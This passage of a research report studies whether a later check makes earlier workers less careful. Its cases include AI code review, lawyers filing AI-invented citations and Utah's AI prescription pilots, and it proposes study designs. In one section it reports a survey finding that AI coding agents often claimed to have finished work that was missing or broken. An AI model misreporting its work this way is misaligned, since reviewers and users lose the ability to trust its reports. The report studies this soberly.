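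About a third of these respondents answered as freelance or independent developers, many of whom probably have no colleague to review their code. If freelancers inspected their agents' code more thoroughly than company programmers do, that might suggest that programmers check less when someone else will review their work. But freelancers also have different clients, deadlines and experience, which could explain the difference.

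Reviewers are less charitable online. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes one who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". People are more likely to post about a colleague's carelessness than about an uneventful review, so such complaints can't show how common the problem is. Some teams have responded by requiring authors to review their own code before asking anyone else to. In Newman and colleagues' survey, self-review was the non-AI strategy that people most often rated among the two most helpful measures.

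*Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same people under different conditions, because it followed students from individual homework to team projects. They used AI much less when the teams formed, then largely went back to using it, but did not resume checking its output as they had before. But teammates share a task, so this is closer to social loafing than to upstream relaxation. The team projects also came later in the course, when students may have been busier or more used to AI.

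None of these studies compares how carefully the same programmers inspect AI-written code with and without a later reviewer.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

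| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These records cover only what reviewers did, so they don't show how carefully authors read their own code. They also suggest that reviewers ran out of time rather than lost interest, since the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) similarly complain that AI has multiplied the amount of code but not added reviewers.

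If authors who use AI left more mistakes for reviewers to find, reviewers should send their work back more often. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion and drew about 9% more comments, but they went through no more rounds of review. This is weak, indirect evidence that authors aren't careless with AI, because hurried reviewers may also send less back. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other research that found AI-generated code went through more rounds of review than human-written code.

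He and colleagues looked for escaped errors by counting reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. But at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, they estimated that each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Each change might therefore be a little safer while more mistakes reach users overall, as in the welfare office whose director puts more claims through the software. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed or that someone fixed in another way.

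Reverts did not become more common as human review declined. This may be partly because authors had relied heavily on human reviewers and became more careful when there was less review. But the automated reviews may have caught the problems that human reviewers used to catch, the human reviews may have caught few problems, or the AI may have started writing better code.

Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects. These reviewers approved the code 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming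 more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would also do both if they found fewer faults, and the agents received updates during the study. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers had a growing backlog. The study looks at how reviewers respond to work they have seen, so it doesn't show whether authors take less care because a reviewer will check their work.

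### When software reviews first

An automated reviewer checks code after the author writes it and before a human reviews it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested the effect of this earlier check on human reviewers in an experiment with 29 developers. Some reviewed programs unaided, while others started from a review written by ChatGPT.

The developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and tended to comment on the same parts of the code, while those working unaided commented on a much wider variety of places. The automated review didn't help developers find more serious problems, though *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that they identified more minor ones in the same experiment. The automated review also didn't save time, even when the researchers simulated an excellent one.

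This is direct evidence that an automated first check changes where people look. The same risk arises when radiologists see software's assessment of a mammogram. ChatGPT's reviews from 2024 are a poor guide to how many faults current tools find. People might follow a better tool's suggestions even more closely, which would be harmless where the tool is right, but they could fail to check for the faults it misses.

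*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer on average to close. Some of the delay may have come from answering irrelevant comments, or from larger or harder changes. Longer closing times alone don't show that anyone became more or less careful.

It is less clear whether authors relax because software will review their code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents said that authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. These authors may not trust the automated reviewer enough to rely on it. But an author who expects it to catch mistakes and then ignores its comments would get almost no protection from it.

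### Who checked the citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*?

Court records can show in much more detail who relied on whom. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance case in a California federal court, lawyers from two firms filed a ten-page brief that used AI research on April 14, 2025. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the dispute, found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing. Three lawyers explained in sworn statements what they had assumed.

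| Lawyer | What the lawyer did | What the lawyer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George | Used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning them | His notes were accurate, and someone had checked the citations before filing |
| An associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief, checking the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline | Someone had already checked the outline's citations |
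| A partner at K&L Gates | Gave general comments on the draft | The outline's citations were accurate, and final preparation would include a check |

Only the K&L Gates partner clearly described expecting a later check, and even for him this can't be the whole explanation. He reviewed the draft on Saturday, and Copeland's firm agreed to finalise it on Sunday. He also said he had not doubted the citations because he respected Copeland and had worked with him for years.

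The associate, like the bomber crew in the Minot incident, trusted someone who had acted earlier. He checked the cases he had found himself but skipped those from a senior colleague, though all were going into the same brief. Copeland's first mistake looks more like trust in the AI and time pressure, since he was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the filing. He said he should have checked the citations or explicitly asked his colleagues to, but he didn't say he had counted on them to do it.

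Wilner then emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not verify. They corrected those and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had identified. But Wilner had raised only two of about nine faulty citations. The lawyers treated his two queries as a complete check, although finding two bad citations was a good reason to suspect the rest.

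Wilner struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. The lawyers wrote their statements while facing sanctions, so they had reason to present the mistake as a misunderstanding between colleagues, but Wilner said he had no reason to doubt their accounts. The case shows that such assumptions can let errors through, but not how carefully the same lawyers would have worked alone.

### Second reviews that failed in 2026

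A large firm's formal second review can miss invented citations too. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell apologised on April 18 for inaccurate AI-generated citations in an emergency motion. According to PYMNTS, the firm admitted that its AI policies had not been followed and that a secondary review had missed the errors. The opposing lawyers found them.

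The second reviewer's failure to catch the errors doesn't show that the first lawyer relied on that review. Because this was an emergency motion, both the author and the reviewer may have been in a hurry. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. This fits a lapse on one rushed document better than a general habit of carelessness, unless the lawyers prepared the other filings without AI.

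In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over legal authorities that AI had invented, but fined only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. If his account is right, he had little chance to review the filing properly, and any colleagues who counted on him to catch errors would have been relying on a very limited check.

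Invented citations are also common where there may be no second lawyer to check them. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, writes that a database of such incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, and that many involve small firms or people representing themselves. The growth may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer attention from courts. Still, many of these people presumably trusted the AI or lacked the time or skill to check it, which could explain their mistakes even if they weren't counting on someone else to catch them.

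### Whom do AI developers hold responsible?

People who build AI systems may also expect others to deal with their mistakes. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study of how organisations assemble AI from separate components. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), dividing the work this way can lead people to take responsibility only for the components they directly control, and they may overlook harms elsewhere.

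*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports interviews in which developers ultimately placed the main responsibility on users, even when the developers themselves were committed to preventing harm. One developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, so people who place the final responsibility on someone else do not necessarily care less about the result.

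Both sets of interviews recorded opinions about responsibility, not how thoroughly anyone tested a product. A developer at the welfare office's software supplier might test the program carefully on complete files and leave incomplete ones to the caseworker. That would be sensible if the caseworker knew about the gap, but dangerous if the caseworker assumed the software handled incomplete files too. The developer might also leave incomplete files to the caseworker because the contract divided the work that way, or because the supplier never saw the office's files. To show upstream relaxation, researchers would need evidence that the developer would have tested incomplete files if no caseworker had been checking the results.

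More recent work describes responsibility moving from authors to reviewers within software projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when an author has not made clear why a change is needed, whether it works or who will take responsibility for it. An author who tests code carefully but does not explain it still leaves this work to reviewers, so the amount of debt does not directly measure the author's care.

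### Do AI agents take less care when others are involved?

AI agents can be upstream workers too, when another agent or a person reviews their output. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models reason less carefully when faced with a simulated consensus of other models. However, a consensus gives a model a reason to think an answer is correct, which the promise of a later review does not. The result is therefore more like a second checker trusting the first than an upstream worker taking less care because someone will check the work later.

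A direct test would give an AI agent the same task many times and mention a later reviewer in only half of the runs. If each run starts without memory of the others, fatigue and learning from earlier runs can't affect the results, as they could with people. The wording would need care, because "someone will review this" could read as permission to submit a rough draft or as a warning to get everything right.

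In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said their agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Reviewers need to know this, but it is not evidence that the agents were relying on them. The agents may have misunderstood the task or failed to notice what was missing, and they might have made the same claims without a reviewer.

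## How could one detect that a later check made earlier workers careless?

When the welfare office adds its supervisor, the number of recorded errors will almost certainly rise, even if the caseworker is as careful as ever. Suppose the caseworker decides 1,000 claims a month and gets 20 wrong. Without a supervisor, the office learns of a mistake only when a claimant complains, perhaps three times a month. If the supervisor finds 16 of the 20, recorded errors rise from three to at least 16, and a manager could easily conclude that the caseworker had stopped trying.

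Recorded infection rates in hospitals can also rise artificially when staff get better at finding infections, according to *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery. The review cites a study that found higher rates where the audits were better. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication safety in intensive care, reports 0.95 medication errors per patient per day under direct observation, but as few as 0.02 in voluntary reports. A ward that switched from voluntary reports to direct observation could therefore record almost 50 times as many errors, even if its nurses worked just as carefully as before.

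To avoid this, the office has to count errors in the caseworkers' decisions before the supervisor sees them, and count them the same way before and after the supervisor arrives. It could save a copy of every decision as the caseworker submits it. An auditor would then decide a random sample of those claims again, with copies from both periods shuffled together and the dates removed. The share of sampled decisions that the caseworkers got wrong in each period is the upstream error rate. Comparing the same copies with the letters that went out shows what share of the errors the supervisor caught and how many escaped. Counting only escaped errors would not be enough, because a careless caseworker with a sharp supervisor can produce the same number as a careful caseworker with a weak one.

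An audit that caseworkers know about is also a downstream check. *Beyond the operating room* describes a surveillance effect, in which infection rates may fall because staff know someone is counting infections. If the office announces its audit, it should do so well before the supervisor starts, so that the audit affects the periods before and after that date equally.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

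Auditors miss errors too, but two auditors who check the same work can estimate how many they missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has marks.

Suppose one auditor finds 40 errors in a set of files and another, working separately, finds 30. They have 24 in common. The second auditor found 24 of the first one's 40 errors, or 60%. If that auditor also found 60% of all the errors, the 30 they found are 60% of the total:

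estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the auditors found 46 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a total of 55 errors would also be plausible.

The calculation assumes that an auditor is no more or less likely to find an error that the other has found. In practice, some errors are easier to spot than others, so both auditors find the same easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If a misleading form had caused another 20 errors that neither auditor could recognise, the true total would be 70 and the formula would still give 50. The overlap also tends to grow when one auditor can see the other's marks.

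The caseworker and supervisor can't serve as the two auditors because the supervisor sees only the errors the caseworker left uncorrected, so their findings would have no overlap to count.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can avoid estimating the total number of errors by planting errors themselves. In the welfare office, they would alter some of the software's drafts, for example by moving a decimal point in a claimant's income, and count how many of these errors the caseworker corrects before passing the file on. They would compare caseworkers who expect a supervisor to check the file with caseworkers who don't. Because the researchers know where every planted error is, neither a better auditor nor a month of harder claims can distort the count.

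The planted errors must look like real ones and be rare enough that workers don't start looking for them. Bunn worried that guards in a mock attack know a test is under way. Errors scattered through ordinary files are less obvious, though caseworkers may still tell each other about them. Someone also has to remove every planted error before a letter goes out. Recording effort also helps, because care may drop some time before accuracy does. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* counted both the cross-checks people made and the failures they found.

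The number of errors needed is larger than most managers would guess. Suppose caseworkers who expect no later check find 90% of planted errors, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 85%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula for each group is:

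*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

In the simulation described earlier, the 82 nurses had 640 opportunities in total to find an error, fewer than this calculation requires for one group.

Even 680 errors are enough only if each goes to a different caseworker. Thirty errors given to one person mostly show how good that person is at catching errors. When caseworkers receive several errors each, researchers multiply 680 by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per caseworker and *ρ* measures how similar one person's results are to each other. The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.05, which here means that caseworkers' detection rates typically differ from the average by about seven percentage points.

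| Caseworkers in each group | Planted errors for each caseworker | Planted errors in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 680 | 1 | 680 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 41 | 2,050 |
| 40 | about 110 | about 4,400 |
| 34 or fewer | No number is enough | – |

An office with 60 caseworkers therefore can't reliably detect a five-point fall by splitting them into two groups, however many errors it plants. It could detect a much larger fall, or it could test each caseworker under both conditions.

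### Separating the check from the knowledge of it

A new supervisor corrects errors, and caseworkers also know that their errors will be corrected. A two-by-two experiment varies the correction and the knowledge of it separately by randomly assigning caseworkers to one of four conditions. The table reuses the figures from the report's first worked example, in which caseworkers double their errors and the supervisor catches 80% of them.

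| | No supervisor reads the files | A supervisor reads the files |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers believe nobody will check | 2% wrong when submitted, 2% after any review | 2% wrong when submitted, 0.4% after review |
| Caseworkers believe a supervisor will check | 4% wrong when submitted, 4% after any review | 4% wrong when submitted, 0.8% after review |

Within a column, only the caseworkers' belief changes, so the difference between the top and bottom cells shows how much they relax. The difference across a row shows what the supervisor catches. In practice, the office is choosing between the top left and bottom right cells. An ordinary before-and-after study compares only those two cells, so it can't separate the two effects.

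Two of the conditions require deception. In the bottom left, claimants would also lose a protection that their caseworker is counting on, so the researchers would need to hold every letter and correct it before posting it. A hidden supervisor can't return files without revealing the check, so the experiment would miss anything caseworkers learn from having their mistakes sent back. Researchers should ask participants afterwards what they had believed. For most workplaces, a simulation with invented claimants is better, and participants can agree in advance that some instructions may be untrue.

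### Comparing people with themselves

A go-kart study illustrates why it can help to test the same person with and without protection. Streff and Geller (1988), in *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, had people drive around an oval track for two sets of 15 laps. Some wore a seat belt throughout, some never did, and others put one on or took it off between the sets. Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, the dissertation on which the article is apparently based, reports that the 56 drivers were psychology students randomly assigned to these conditions.

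Belted drivers went no faster than unbelted ones in either set of laps. But drivers who put a belt on after the first set sped up more than drivers who had worn one all along. The published statistics imply that their lap times fell by about four percentage points more.

The group comparison could have missed this for two reasons. Some people drive much faster than others with or without a belt, and in a small study those differences can hide a modest effect. Comparing each driver's second set with their own first set removes those differences. Streff also suggested a contrast effect, in which people notice protection mainly when it changes. During the first set, belted drivers didn't feel significantly safer than unbelted ones. Drivers who took their belts off for the second set felt less safe than before, and those who put them on tended to feel safer.

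The evidence for compensation is weaker than it first appears. Everyone sped up with practice, so drivers who put a belt on are most fairly compared with those who stayed unbelted, and the difference between these two groups was not significant. The drivers who later put belts on also seem to have started slowest, so they had more room to improve. Those who took their belts off felt less safe but did not slow down.

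The safety magazine article *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* (ISHN) argues that risk compensation can be tested directly only by comparing the same people under different conditions. This is too strict, because large enough randomly assigned groups would also reveal an average difference. The contrast effect is a better reason to follow individuals, since caseworkers might become less careful when a supervisor arrives and return to their earlier level of care within a month. Comparing offices that have had supervisors for years with offices that never had one would then correctly find no long-run difference but miss the temporary one. Streff proposed testing how long the contrast lasts by putting a day or more between the two sets of trials.

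In the welfare office, each caseworker could work for some weeks with a supervisor checking their work and some without. Half should start with the supervisor, and a few should stay in one condition throughout to show how much people change with practice alone. Researchers might discard data from the first week after each switch, because habits carry over. If everyone responded to the supervisor by about the same amount, roughly 650 planted errors in each condition would be enough to detect the five-point fall, even with only 20 caseworkers. If some relaxed a lot and others not at all, the study would need more caseworkers.

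### Introducing the check one team at a time

Many organisations wouldn't accept an experiment but would accept a gradual rollout, which can be nearly as useful. The office could give supervisors to two of its six teams in March, two in June and two in September, drawing lots for the order. Teams still waiting in the spring show what would have happened without a supervisor.

Suppose the March teams' upstream error rate goes from 2.0% in February to 3.1% in April, while the waiting teams' rate goes from 2.2% to 2.7% because a new benefit rule has confused everyone. The difference-in-differences estimate is the first change minus the second, 1.1 minus 0.5, or 0.6 percentage points. The subtraction removes any steady difference between the teams and any change that affects all of them equally. Research on American seat-belt laws used the same kind of variation, because states passed the laws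 in different years.

The estimate is valid only if the two sets of teams would have changed by the same amount without supervisors. That is unlikely if managers choose the order, because they will probably send the first supervisors to teams that have just had a bad month. Those teams would tend to improve anyway, which could hide a decline in care. Several months of audits before March would show whether the teams had been following similar trends. The comparison teams must also not have supervisors yet. By September, the March teams have had half a year to adapt and may still be changing, so they make a poor comparison for the last two teams. With only six teams, a single resignation could account for 0.6 points.

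### Suspending the check

An office that already has supervisors could suspend their checks for two weeks without telling caseworkers. The caseworkers would have no reason to change how they work, so the errors in the letters sent out would show how many they make while relying on a check. If the office then announces the suspension and continues it for another two weeks, any improvement suggests that caseworkers had been relaxing. For example, if the error rate fell from 4% to 2.5% but stayed level in similar teams with no suspension, relaxing would account for about 1.5 percentage points.

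The unannounced weeks are hard to defend. Claimants who never agreed to take part could lose money they need for rent, and caseworkers would send out mistakes that they reasonably expected someone to catch. The weeks would also deliberately put caseworkers in a position like that of the Zurich controller on the night of the Überlingen collision, who did not know that his conflict alert was missing.

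Suspending the supervisors' check without notice is usually unnecessary, because researchers can measure the same error rate from copies of the caseworkers' decisions saved before review, while the supervisors keep working. An unannounced suspension makes sense only where nobody can record the work before the check and where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with an internal report. Even then, an ethics committee should approve it, the researchers should decide in advance how many errors will end it, and someone should review everything that went out during the suspension.

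### A study of Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues patients' first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service is for adults, doesn't cover severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. The table is based on the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

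| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | – |

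ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly reviews of a sample in stage 3, so a researcher would first have to find out what the doctors actually do. Before each move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The upstream workers here are mainly the developers who build, test and update the system. The pilot withdraws a check instead of adding one, so if the check had made developers less careful, they should test more thoroughly as doctors step back. The two doctors in stage 1 might also rely on each other. A study would need the following records from every stage that has them.

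| What to record | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation before any doctor changes it, with the date and software version | The upstream error rate |
| The tests developers ran before each update, and the faults they found | The developers' care |
| Each doctor's separate verdict and the time it took | The doctors' care, and how often they disagree with each other |
| Mistakes that reached patients, and how serious they were | Escaped errors |
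| Each patient's skin and side effects at fixed times after the prescription | Benefit and harm |

Utah already collects some of this in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rates each disagreement between the AI and a clinician by medical risk. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that a third party would validate the company's data. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a state official said the acne pilot's monthly reports include figures such as patient numbers and observed outcomes. Those figures alone couldn't show whether developers had become more careful.

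The doctors' routine reviews could not detect carelessness either, because the way doctors select cases changes between stages. Suppose that in one month of stage 3 the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions and 5% are wrong. A random sample of 100 should contain about five mistakes. If doctors also review 40 cases with side effects or escalations and find 20 mistakes in them, their recorded error rate is 25 out of 140, or 18%. In stage 1 they would have recorded 5% for the same system. An independent panel of dermatologists should therefore judge a random sample from every stage, without knowing which stage each case came from.

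Even with perfect records, nobody could separate the effect of stage from the effect of time, because every stage 3 patient comes after every stage 1 patient. By stage 3, the developers will have fixed faults, the doctors will have had more practice, and the patients may be less keen on new technology than those who signed up in the first week. If the AI's recommendations improve as doctors step back, the developers may be taking more care, or they may have had more time.

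The conditions for moving to the next stage add a bias in the other direction. If the 95% target applied to exactly 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 94% would have a 44% chance of passing. Systems that pass have had slightly better luck than average, so their results should fall a little in the next stage even if nothing has changed. The first stage is also small. With 100 patients in one stage and 500 in the next, a standard statistical test would miss a real fall in agreement from 95% to 90% at least half the time.

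The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each of these agreements "a controlled test". They limit the risk to patients, but a controlled experiment would also need a comparison group treated at the same time. After the first 100 patients, Nolla could keep sending a random half of new cases to doctors for advance approval, while prescriptions in the other half went straight to patients. Telling doctors in each case whether a colleague would also review it would test whether they rely on each other. Researchers could add invented patients with planted mistakes without exposing any real person to a wrong prescription.

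This would not work for the developers, because they build one system for all patients and can't take more care for only half of them. Their expectations would have to vary by period instead. The state could require advance approval in some months and allow later review in others, in random order, and tell the developers before each update which rule would apply. At most about eleven months would remain after stage 1, so there would be few switches. An update tested under one rule would also still be running under the next.

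Utah's other pilots could supply more comparisons. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must approve the first 250 requests in a pilot by the company Legion and review the next 1,000 after the fact, before moving to monthly random samples. Doctronic was still in its first phase after about three months, with a clinician authorising every request. Companies that reach each stage at different times resemble the welfare teams that get their supervisors in different months. But the order is not randomised, each company moves on only when its results are good, and a handful of companies prescribing different drugs would be too few to separate the effect of the check from their other differences.
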